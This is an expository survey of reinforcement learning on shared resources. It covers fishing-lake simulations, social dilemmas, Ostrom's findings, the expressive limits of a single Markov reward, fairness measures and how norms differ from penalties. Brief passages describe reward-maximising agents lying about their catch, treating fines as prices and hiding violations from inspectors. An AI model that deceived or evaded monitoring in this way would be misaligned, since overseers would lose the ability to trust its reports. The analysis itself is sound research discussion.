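# Reward maximisation in reinforcement learning and its limits for agents that share resources with others

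## Background: reward, shared resources and norms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal called the reward. The agent tries actions, receives a reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that brought high rewards, without being shown which action is right. Researchers worked out most of the basic theory for one agent at a time, such as a program that plays chess or a robot that learns to walk. Other agents affect what such an agent learns only so far as they affect its reward.

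If agents that share a fishery, aquifer or pasture each maximise their own reward, together they can ruin the resource they all depend on. People have the same problem, and many communities manage it with norms about who may take what.

### A lake with five agents

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a test of whether language models can manage a shared resource. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how many tons to catch without seeing the others' decisions. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population never recovers. Each run lasts up to 12 months.

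If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons double to 100. The agents can repeat this every month, and after a year each has caught 120 tons. If instead they all catch as much as they can in the first month, they split 100 tons, get 20 each on average, and leave no fish to breed.

Smaller excesses also do damage. Suppose each agent takes 15 tons. That leaves 25, which double to 50. If each agent tries to take 15 again, the total of 75 tons exceeds the 50 available, so they empty the lake in the second month and finish with about 25 tons each. The lake would have recovered if they had not fished for a month. Agents can also fish too little. If each takes 5 tons a month, the lake stays full, but most of the possible growth is wasted and each agent has only 60 tons after a year.

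### How a reinforcement learning agent works

The lake has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the situation the agent faces, here the stock of fish. The action is the catch it asks for, and the reward is the number of tons it lands. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state; it may fix one action or give each action a probability. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) uses a version of the lake small enough to write down as a table, with ten stock levels plus the dead lake, and eight catch sizes from 0 to 50 tons.

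The agent's objective is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.9, a ton of fish caught next month counts as 0.9 tons now, and a ton caught a year from now counts as about 0.28. At γ = 0, only the immediate catch counts. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. At γ = 0.9, catching 10 tons a month forever has a return of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, while catching 20 tons now and nothing afterwards because the lake is dead has a return of 20.

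At the start the agent knows none of these figures and has to estimate them. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the agent's estimate for taking 10 tons from a full lake is 60, and its highest estimate for any action at a full lake is 80. It takes 10 tons, the others do the same, and the lake refills. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 10 + 0.9 × 80 = 82. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way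 there, from 60 to 62.2. Over many repetitions, later rewards affect the estimates for the earlier actions that made them possible. In problems with too many states for a table, a neural network produces the estimates.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value could settle on a mediocre one because its first try of a better one went badly. Learners therefore explore, and a common method is to take a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) started their learners at ε = 1, where every action is random, and lowered it to 0.1 during training. Exploration has side effects on a shared lake, where a random choice among the eight catch sizes averages about 21 tons, more than twice what each agent can sustainably take.

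### Three meanings of "greedy"

The word "greedy" turns up all over this literature, and its meanings have little to do with one another.

In computer science, acting greedily means taking the action with the highest estimated value instead of exploring. Because that value includes later rewards, the greedy choice may well be the patient one. For example, if the others also hold back and γ is 0.9, the highest-valued action at a full lake is to take 10 tons and leave the rest.

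In ordinary speech, a greedy agent is often a short-sighted one, which gives little weight to later rewards. A single fisher on the lake can take all 100 tons at once, or 50 tons every month for ever. The steady catch has a return of 50/(1 − γ), which exceeds 100 whenever γ is above one half. A fisher with a higher γ therefore keeps the lake stocked out of self-interest, while one with a lower γ empties it but hurts nobody else. Piatti and colleagues observe that even a selfish agent has to hold back if it maximises its long-term reward. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained one learner alone on a patch of apples that regrow faster the more apples are left nearby, and it learned to harvest sustainably.

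Greed can also mean selfishness, which depends on what the reward measures. A designer can keep the algorithm, the discount factor and the rule for choosing actions, and replace each agent's own catch with a team reward, the sum or average of everyone's catches. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two rewards on the lake with five Q-learners, using γ = 0.9 and greedy action choice after training. Learners rewarded with their own catch each asked for about 48 tons from a full lake, and the fish stock collapsed in the first month. Learners rewarded with the average catch kept the stock alive for all 12 months, but how much they caught depended on exploration during training. When half of their training actions were random, as for the selfish learners, they caught only 2 tons each over the year. When a tenth were random, they caught 113 tons each on average, though they split the catch unequally.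 With half of the actions random, the random catches alone probably took more than the lake could replace, so a learner with a team reward did best by not fishing.

Each kind of greed can occur alone. An agent with a team reward and γ = 0.99 that always takes its highest-valued action is greedy only in its action choice, which is the computer scientist's sense of the word. An agent with a team reward and γ = 0 that picks its actions with some randomness is only short-sighted, and will tend to favour emptying the lake this month for the benefit of all five. An agent with γ = 0.99 that picks its actions with some randomness but counts only its own catch is selfish, but neither short-sighted nor greedy in its action choice.

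### Markov games and social dilemmas

When one agent acts alone, the next state depends on the current state and that agent's action. With several agents, it depends on the current state and all of their actions. The standard model of this is a Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, a reward function for each player, and a discount factor. The lake is a Markov game with five players.

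The simplest learner for such a game is a self-interested learner, which trains only on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Leibo and colleagues point out that this environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Analysts often ask where the agents' policies could settle. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

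The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual demonstration. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and each receives a payoff that depends on both choices:

| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Two players who each maximise their own payoff therefore get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

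A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if they all do so. Leibo and colleagues define it for two players with four quantities: R for mutual cooperation (3 in the table), P for mutual defection (1), T for defecting against a cooperator (5) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). Mutual cooperation must beat both mutual defection and being exploited, so R > P and R > S. It must also beat taking turns at exploiting each other, so 2R > T + S. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be T > R, which they label greed, P > S, which they label fear, or both. Greed here is a property of the payoffs that would tempt any player. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the conditions separately for each player, which allows for games where the two can gain different amounts. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both greed and fear. Chicken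 contains only greed. The Stag Hunt contains only fear, so a player defects only because the partner might.

A table with two choices treats cooperation as a single act, but Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Matrix* that cooperation in life consists of many small acts, such as walking forward or opening a door, none of which is cooperative in itself. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels to whole policies. They let cooperative and defecting policies play each other for a full run, put the resulting returns in the table, and check whether the inequalities hold. If so, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

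### Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's findings

The lake is what economists call a common-pool resource. It is hard to keep people from using such a resource, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, forests and groundwater are other examples. It is also hard to keep people from using a public good, such as a weather forecast, but one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

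In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin predicted that an open commons ends in ruin, using a pasture as his example. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder goes on adding animals until the pasture fails. Many scholars and officials concluded that only a government or private owners could save such a resource.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, checked this against what communities do. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and coded those with enough detail, including 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how, and the other 11 had no organisation. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well. Ostrom hoped to find the specific rules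 that led to success but gave up because the rules varied too much. The team counted 112 kinds of harvesting rule alone. The long-lived systems did share more general features. They had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, users who helped make those rules, monitors who were users themselves or answered to them, and graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that start very low and rise if the same person offends again.

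Only well-documented cases were coded, so the counts do not show how often communities succeed, and Ostrom stressed that many fail. The successful cases do refute the claim that ruin is inevitable. Her laboratory experiments suggest that Hardin's prediction applies when people cannot communicate. Participants who could not talk to one another overused a common pool even more than the equilibrium analysis predicted. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines reached about 90 per cent of the best possible result.

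### Norms

A norm is a shared standard of what one may, must or must not do, often backed by disapproval or punishment. "Nobody takes more than 10 tons a month" would be a norm on the lake if the agents held one another to it. If five agents each take 10 tons only because each has separately found that this catch pays best, they have no norm, and nothing keeps them at 10 tons once another amount pays better. A sanction is a penalty that agents impose on one who breaks a norm, such as a fine or a month's exclusion from the lake. Norms don't have to be written down or backed by a government, and many of the rules that Ostrom recorded were neither.

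### The kinds of evidence

Theory comes first, with proofs and arguments about what a single reward can express, how following a norm differs from maximising a reward, and why self-interested learners exhaust what they share. Simulations with small learners come next. They test remedies one at a time (rewards that count others' welfare, reciprocity, payments and contracts, shared rules). The experimenter controls everything in these simulations, so causes are easy to isolate, but it is unclear how far the results generalise. Experiments with language models follow, first without further training and then after reinforcement learning in social dilemmas. Studies of people and of systems in use come last. They are closest to the situations that matter in practice, but they are the hardest to interpret because many things vary at once.

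## Theory: why reinforcement learning maximises one reward, and what that cannot express

A designer who cares about all five fishers on the lake still has to give a standard learner a single number to maximise. This has large practical advantages, and most researchers treat it as a harmless convention. But several groups have proved that a single number cannot express some goals, and some of the clearest examples concern fairness between people.

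### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this convention as the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum (the average over chance outcomes) of one number that the agent receives over time. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. Some researchers are uncomfortable with the hypothesis, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it as one of the field's three dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

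*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger claim than Sutton's hypothesis, which concerns which goals a reward can represent. It proposes that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence will emerge in an agent that maximises even a simple reward, provided its environment is rich enough. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. The paper's main artificial example is AlphaZero, a program whose reward was zero until the end of a game of Go and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward alone it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

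Go has an agreed definition of winning, so AlphaZero's success is little evidence about cases where the designer cannot define winning. Silver and colleagues also treat other agents as part of the environment, and they expect a reward maximiser to become socially intelligent because anticipating and influencing others increases its reward. The skills they have in mind include bluffing and hiding information, so a fisher that lied about its catch would count as socially intelligent. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, argues for vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective.

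### What one number makes easy

The return has a convenient structure: it equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state onwards. The highest achievable values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where E stands for the average over the possible next states s′. An agent can solve a problem that stretches over thousands of steps by making neighbouring estimates agree.

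The procedure also always converges. If every entry in any two tables of estimates is replaced with the right-hand side of the equation, the largest gap between the tables shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce a gap of 100 to about 0.5 or less, so all starting tables converge to the same answer. Q-learning, which uses only sampled steps, also converges to that answer if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The guarantee covers tables in an environment whose rules stay fixed. It does not extend to neural networks in general, or to environments where other agents are also learning.

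With a Markov reward, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state, called a stationary policy. Someone who wants the largest total catch from the lake needs to know how many fish are left, but not who caught the others. Ignoring that history saves a great deal of computation, but it is a problem for anyone who wants equal catches, because equality depends on how much each person has already caught.

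Abel and Ho (2026) observe in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the history of rewards has more to do with ease of computation than with what rewards can express. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a reward that depends on the whole past may be a poor target for learning, because the number of possible pasts grows very quickly with their length.

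A single number is also convenient for training a system and for comparing two versions of it. When developers train a language model on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to score the preferred answers higher, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. For mathematics or code, an automatic check can supply the number. *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025), a lecture for students at Edinburgh, covers this kind of training alongside the reward hypothesis. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that most methods for learning a reward from data fit a single Markov reward, and so assume that what people want has that form.

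### When a goal has the form of a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what conditions a person's preferences must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis itself. They define a goal as a ranking of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Since chance may decide which history occurs, the goal must also rank lotteries over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every history length beyond some point, the lottery it produces ranks at least as high as the other's.

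They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a ranking exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them is better.
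- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends on that step alone.

All but the last come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. None is beyond dispute. Some philosophers think that justice and mercy are not comparable, which would violate completeness. Some people understand norms as prohibitions so strict that no gain could justify even a tiny risk of breaking them. Such prohibitions would violate continuity.

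The last axiom needs a way to talk about strength of preference without numbers, and lotteries provide one. Someone who prefers A to B exactly as strongly as C to D will find an even chance of A or D just as good as an even chance of B or C. With strength defined in this way, the five axioms together guarantee a utility u for every history such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every step t and every history h that comes after it. This is the same split into now and later that the Bellman equation relies on. Because γ may differ from step to step, the theorem covers fixed discounting, undiscounted totals and tasks that end. Bowling and colleagues also formalised it in the proof-checking language Lean.

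Turn-taking is an everyday goal that breaks the last axiom. If a designer is handing out units one at a time to Ann and Ben, and considers a unit for either person equally good, the strength of preference between them is zero. But if Ann receives a unit first, the designer prefers that the next one go to Ben. This preference has a positive strength, which can't be obtained by multiplying the original zero by any factor γ.

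### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues had earlier approached the question through policies. In their simplest set-up, a task divides all deterministic policies (which fix one action for each state) into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and no other policy is. They proved that some tasks have no such reward. In one example, the agent moves on a grid, the state is its position, and the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is. A reward that makes "always left" and "always up" both optimal also makes it optimal to go left in some squares and up in others, which the task doesn't accept.

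Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Handing out two units, one to each person, has the same structure if the state does not record who got the earlier unit. Let a and b be the rewards for giving the earlier unit to Ann and to Ben, and let c and d be the rewards for giving the later unit to Ann and to Ben. "Ann, then Ben" must beat "Ann, then Ann", so a + d > a + c, which means d > c. "Ben, then Ann" must beat "Ben, then Ben", so b + c > b + d, which means c > d, and no rewards can satisfy both conditions.

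Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. The exact fractions mean little because random sets of policies don't represent what people want, but the failures are clearly not limited to a few contrived examples.

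Some of the failures are harmless. For example, a task may distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that such policies produce identical histories, so no sensible goal would rank one above the other. They accept the two-action example as a real limit and attribute it to the temporal axiom.

Several rewards together can express some tasks that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy acceptable if its return on each of several rewards reaches a threshold. The sharing task can then be expressed with one reward that counts Ann's units, another that counts Ben's, and a threshold of one unit for each. Miura proves that thresholds of this kind can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from the harmless cases just described. However, using thresholds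 departs from expected utility. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one expected return while holding another above a threshold can violate both independence and continuity.

Other tasks depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction always to be able to return to the starting point. "Never leave the lake unable to recover" is a rule of the same type. On the GovSim lake, a reward can penalise any catch that leaves fewer than 5 tons, but a lake that collapses at 20 tons needs a different reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, some ordinary reward can express such a task in each known environment, but no single reward can express it in all environments unless the task did not really depend on what is possible. A designer who must work out every lake's collapse point beforehand loses much of the benefit of a system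 that learns by itself.

### Ten units for two people

Suppose an agent has ten units to divide between Ann and Ben. A welfare function turns their two returns into one score. Three common choices are the sum, the minimum (the return of whoever is worse off) and the product. The product is called Nash welfare because it comes from John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. In the last row of the table, an uneven division yields more in total, perhaps because Ann makes better use of what she gets.

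| Ann and Ben receive | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 and 4 | 13 | 4 | 36 |

By the sum, 10/0 and 5/5 are equally good. By either the minimum or the product, 5/5 is better than 10/0, but the two measures rank 9/4 and 5/5 differently. Moving from 5/5 to 9/4 raises the product from 25 to 36, so Ann's gain of four units outweighs Ben's loss of one. The same move lowers the minimum from 5 to 4, and would do so however much Ann gained.

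In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) take the n-th root of the product of n people's returns, which ranks fixed divisions in the same order as the product itself. They favour this function because moving a little from a richer person to a poorer one always raises it, and because measuring one person's return in different units doesn't change the ranking. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) prove that Nash welfare is essentially the only function that meets four conditions. More for someone and less for nobody must count as an improvement, people's names must not matter, small changes must not cause jumps, and only the ratios by which returns change may count. The minimum fails the first condition, because giving Ann an extra unit when Ben has less leaves it unchanged. The last condition is the contestable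 one, because it makes a rise from 1 unit to 2 worth as much as a rise from 100 to 200, which an egalitarian has no obvious reason to accept.

Suppose the agent instead tosses a fair coin and gives all ten units to the winner. Each person's expected share is 5 units, but after the toss one has 10 and the other has 0. If the designer applies the welfare function to the expected shares, the minimum is 5 and the product is 25, the same as for the equal split. If the designer applies it to the actual shares and then averages over heads and tails, both are 0.

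Mandal and Gan score expected shares. Fan and colleagues score actual shares, because they do not want to call a policy fair if every run of it is unfair. The difference matters when an equal split wastes some of the resource. If each person gets 4.9 units instead of 5, the product of expected shares is 24.01 for the split and 25 for the coin toss, so Mandal and Gan's method prefers the coin toss. A fair lottery may be the best anyone can offer for a single indivisible item, but the loser of a lottery for ten tons of fish would have good reason to complain, because the fish could have been divided.

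### Weighted sums and Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate ask when a goal defined over several rewards, such as one for each person, reduces to a single Markov reward. They require the single reward to rank all policies in the same order as the original goal. Agreement on the best policy alone would not be enough, they argue, because in complex environments learners rarely find the best policy, and the reward has to steer them correctly among the imperfect ones. Their theorem says that the reduction works only if the goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum,

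R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

with fixed weights w₁ to wₖ. A team reward has this form and causes no difficulty. "Maximise the worst-off person's expected return" does not reduce, except in the degenerate case where the same person is at the bottom, or level with it, under every policy. Strict priority orderings fail as well, and so do goals that count how many people reach some threshold, again with degenerate exceptions.

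Suppose a single reward assigns the value x to giving Ann all 10 units of a resource and the value y to giving them all to Ben. A policy that tosses a coin between these outcomes has the value (x + y)/2, which cannot exceed the larger of x and y. The minimum of the expected shares is 0 when Ann gets everything, 0 when Ben does, and 5 for the coin toss, so no single reward can rank the three policies as this minimum does.

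Nash welfare cannot be built from a logarithmic reward for each person. The product of the returns ranks policies in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, but the logarithm has to apply to each person's total, and rewards arrive step by step. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return equal to the logarithm of another reward's return, leaving aside trivial rewards.

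Their result extends a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the reinforcement learning version, the members are reward functions, the outcomes are whole runs of the environment, and the group is the single reward. The extension took some work because there can be infinitely many runs, and an agent can produce only those lotteries that some policy generates.

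Anyone who rejects weighted sums must reject one of Harsanyi's premises, and which one depends on the kind of fairness they want. Fairness of actual shares breaks the link between the members' preferences and the group's. Ann and Ben each expect 5 units from both the coin toss and the equal split, so neither has a preference, yet the group prefers the split. Fairness of expected shares keeps that link but violates independence. "Everything to Ann" and "everything to Ben" are equally bad, so independence requires them to stay equally bad when each is mixed half and half with "everything to Ben". The first mixture is the coin toss and the second is still "everything to Ben", but the coin toss is better because it gives Ann and Ben equal expected shares.

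### Learning to maximise Nash welfare

Fan and colleagues tried to maximise expected Nash welfare, the version calculated from actual shares, and first proved that this is computationally hard. If indivisible items come up one at a time and the agent decides who gets each one, the best policy is the one that produces the best division of the items. Computer scientists already knew that it is NP-hard to find a division whose Nash welfare is within a certain constant factor of the highest possible. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best policy in every case, even when nothing in the environment is random. Rougher approximations may still be feasible, and easy cases may be common.

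The obstacle disappears for expected shares, because lotteries make every item divisible in expectation. Mandal and Gan show how to compute the best policy when the agent knows how the environment works. They also prove that if the agent has to learn how it works, the shortfall in Nash welfare accumulated during learning can grow exponentially with the number of people, n. Much of that growth comes from measuring welfare as a product of n returns, which itself grows exponentially with n.

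Because exact solutions are out of reach in general, Fan and colleagues modified Q-learning. For each state and action, their algorithm stores a list of expected future returns, one per person, in place of a single value. It also keeps a running list of what each person has received so far in the current run. At each step it chooses the action that maximises

W( R + γᶜ Q(s, a) )

where W is the welfare function, R is the list of discounted returns already received, and c is the number of steps taken so far. The same state can therefore call for different actions, depending on who is behind. Fan and colleagues prove that the stored values converge, though not that the resulting policy is optimal.

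A small example shows why the agent needs the running list. One unit goes at random to Ann or Ben, and the agent then gives a second unit to one of them. An agent that ignores the past picks the person with nothing half the time, so its expected Nash welfare is 1/2. An agent that remembers who got the first unit always achieves 1. With n people, if the agent must leave one person out at the second step, one that ignores the past achieves only 1/n.

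Fan and colleagues then tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks, averaging over 50 runs. In one, a taxi serves several routes and each route counts as a person. Learners that maximised a weighted sum delivered the most passengers but neglected some routes altogether, even with the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare. The modified algorithm had the highest Nash welfare and came second on total deliveries. Switching between routes at fixed intervals did almost as well, but only after the experimenters had searched for the best interval. In the other task, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords, and fixed switching did clearly worse because the agent walked past useful things nearby. The agent that maximised a weighted sum neglected swords, and when the experimenters raised the reward for swords, it collected them and neglected gems instead. The algorithm also learned more slowly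 as the number of routes grew. Both tasks are small grid worlds with a separate table entry for every state, so they show that the method works in principle, but they show little about how it would scale.

### What a richer reward or state can repair

One reply from defenders of the single reward is that any deterministic stationary policy is optimal for some Markov reward. Skalse and Abate accept this. The reward can be 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. But a designer who can write that reward already knows the right action in every state, so the agent has nothing left to discover. The reply also doesn't cover policies that depend on the past or choose actions at random.

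A better reply is to let the reward depend on history. Bowling and colleagues show that if a goal satisfies all the axioms except temporal γ-indifference, a suitable reward always exists. It pays the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The undiscounted sum of these rewards equals the utility of the whole history. Suppose the agent hands out the ten units one at a time, and the utility is the product of the two shares. If Ann has a units and Ben has b, giving Ann another raises the product from ab to (a + 1)b, so the reward is b, Ben's current share. Likewise, the reward for giving Ben a unit is Ann's current share. An agent that alternates between them earns 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, for a total of 25, while one that gives all ten units to one person earns nothing.

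This reward depends on the past only through the two running totals. Once the designer adds them to the state, the reward is Markov again, the Bellman equation holds, and ordinary Q-learning can find the best division. The same step provides a reward for the two-unit task that had none. Reward machines generalise this approach by tracking a few relevant events and letting the reward depend on them. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) warns that if the reward may depend on everything that has happened, as in one earlier design, the machine is in theory superfluous.

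Language models already have much of this, because their state normally includes all the text so far. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split a single score for a whole response into step-by-step rewards, each of which depends on the text up to that point.

So a single reward can express fairness of actual shares, provided the state records those shares. Recording them can greatly increase the number of states. If five fishers' total catches can each be any whole number from 0 to 120 tons, there are about 26 billion combinations for every level of the fish stock. Fan and colleagues' hardness result also still applies, because expressing the goal as a single reward does not make it easier to achieve.

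Making the reward depend on more of the history cannot capture the fairness of expected shares. The reward still assigns a number to each history, and a policy's value is the average of those numbers. No such average can rank the coin toss above both of its results, so no reward can rank policies in general by how equal people's chances are. If the toss is a visible event, a designer can reward the agent for tossing the coin, but this rewards only one particular procedure, which the designer must already have judged to be fair. If the randomness is inside the agent's own policy, the history does not record it, so the reward cannot depend on it.

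Reinforcement learning methods can get round this limit on rewards. Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm that estimates each person's expected return separately and adjusts the policy to raise any smooth function of those estimates, including a smooth approximation of the minimum. The designer still has to choose the function and decide whether people are owed equal chances or equal shares.

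## Theory: how following norms differs from maximising a reward

A designer who chooses equal chances or equal shares as the goal still gives the learner a quantity to increase. Eleven tons of fish count for slightly more than ten, and a gain in one place can usually make up for a loss in another. By contrast, the norm "nobody takes more than 10 tons a month" permits a catch of 10 tons and forbids one of 11, however useful the eleventh ton would be. People who follow such a norm can also give their reasons, perhaps that the lake would otherwise run out of fish, or that they gave their word. These reasons differ in kind, and it is not obvious how to add them up.

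### Rightness, goodness and reasons

Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies terms such as "right" and "reason" in general, whether the subject is morality, law or self-interest. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use it to work out which parts of a reinforcement learning system such terms can describe. They distinguish four main families:

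- Deontic terms, such as right, wrong, required, permitted and forbidden. An action is either right or wrong, with no degrees and nothing in between.
- Evaluative terms, such as good, bad and better. These come in degrees, and something can be neither good nor bad.
- Fittingness terms, such as justified and appropriate, which describe responses. Someone who gives to a medical charity because people are dying responds fittingly, while someone who gives the same sum to look good does not.
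- Reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, some more strongly than others.

When a fisher cares only about its own catch, with γ = 0.9, and the other four take 10 tons each, its best policy is to take 10 tons from a full lake. Taking 60 tons is good in the immediate sense, because the reward is 60, but wrong by the standard of the fisher's own interest, because it empties the lake. Actions and policies can therefore be good, right or fitting. A reward comes in degrees, so it cannot be right or wrong. It can at most measure how good an action is, or count as a reason for or against it.

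Knoks and Slavkovik argue that there are usually several reasons for and against an action, and a single number cannot keep them separate. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning. You ought to save the child, but the promise still matters, so you owe your friend an apology. If saving the child scores 100 and dinner scores 5, a maximiser makes the right choice, but the two scores don't show that an apology is due. A designer could record the separate terms behind each score, which would help people explain the choice afterwards, but a standard learner would still receive only the total.

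They also treat morality and self-interest as separate domains, each needing its own reward function. One design they criticise, by Noothigattu and colleagues, trained a Pac-Man agent to leave ghosts alone. The agent switched between a policy that maximised points and a more restrained policy learned from demonstrations. The rewards behind the restrained policy mixed credit for eating dots with penalties for eating ghosts, so there was no separate moral standard for judging whether an action was right.

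Separating the two rewards does not guarantee that the moral reward is a good one. In "Cake or Death", a toy problem that Abel, MacGlashan and Littman published in 2016, an agent does not know whether it ought to bake a cake for three people or kill them, but it can ask a companion first. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, so the best policy is to ask and then act on the answer. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that this makes killing the three people morally right in one of the states, only because the reward function rewards it.

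### A penalty is a price

The simplest way to put a norm into a learner is to subtract something from its reward when it breaks the norm. A maximiser treats that penalty as a price. Suppose breaking the catch limit gains a fisher 6 and the fine is 10, but inspectors impose it only half the time. The expected gain is

6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1

so the fisher breaks the rule. To prevent this, the fine would have to exceed 12, or inspectors would have to catch more than 60 per cent of offences. The fisher also has a reason to hide its catch. If hiding it halves the chance of a fine, the expected fine falls from 5 to 2.5, and the fisher will pay up to 2.5 for the concealment. And the calculation is the same whether the 10 is a punishment or a licence fee.

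The designer can raise the fine until no deliberate violation is worthwhile. On the lake, no agent can land more than 100 tons a month, so at γ = 0.9 an agent can gain at most 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 from a violation. A fine of 3,000, imposed half the time, averages 1,500 and so deters every deliberate violation. But suppose that one trip in a hundred goes over the limit by accident. The expected fine is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 3,000 = 15 per trip, which is more than the 10 tons the trip brings in, so the fisher stays in port. A very large penalty makes the agent avoid anything that might lead to a violation, including the activity the norm was meant to regulate.

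### Limits on actions and beliefs about rules

A second method removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, and lets it maximise its reward over the rest. The agent then cannot break a rule to gain a larger reward. However, somebody has to know which actions would break the rule, and if they all would, the agent has nothing left to choose from. This may happen to a driverless car that meets an obstacle when it must not cross a solid line, mount the pavement or block the road.

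A strict order of priorities avoids that deadlock. The agent first minimises violations and uses its reward only to break ties. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use such an order for several values at once, each with its own reward. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to a single blended reward because it allows for different kinds of moral reason, but they object that the order never changes. A life outweighs a dinner promise in the drowning case, but in other situations a promise may matter more than a person's welfare.

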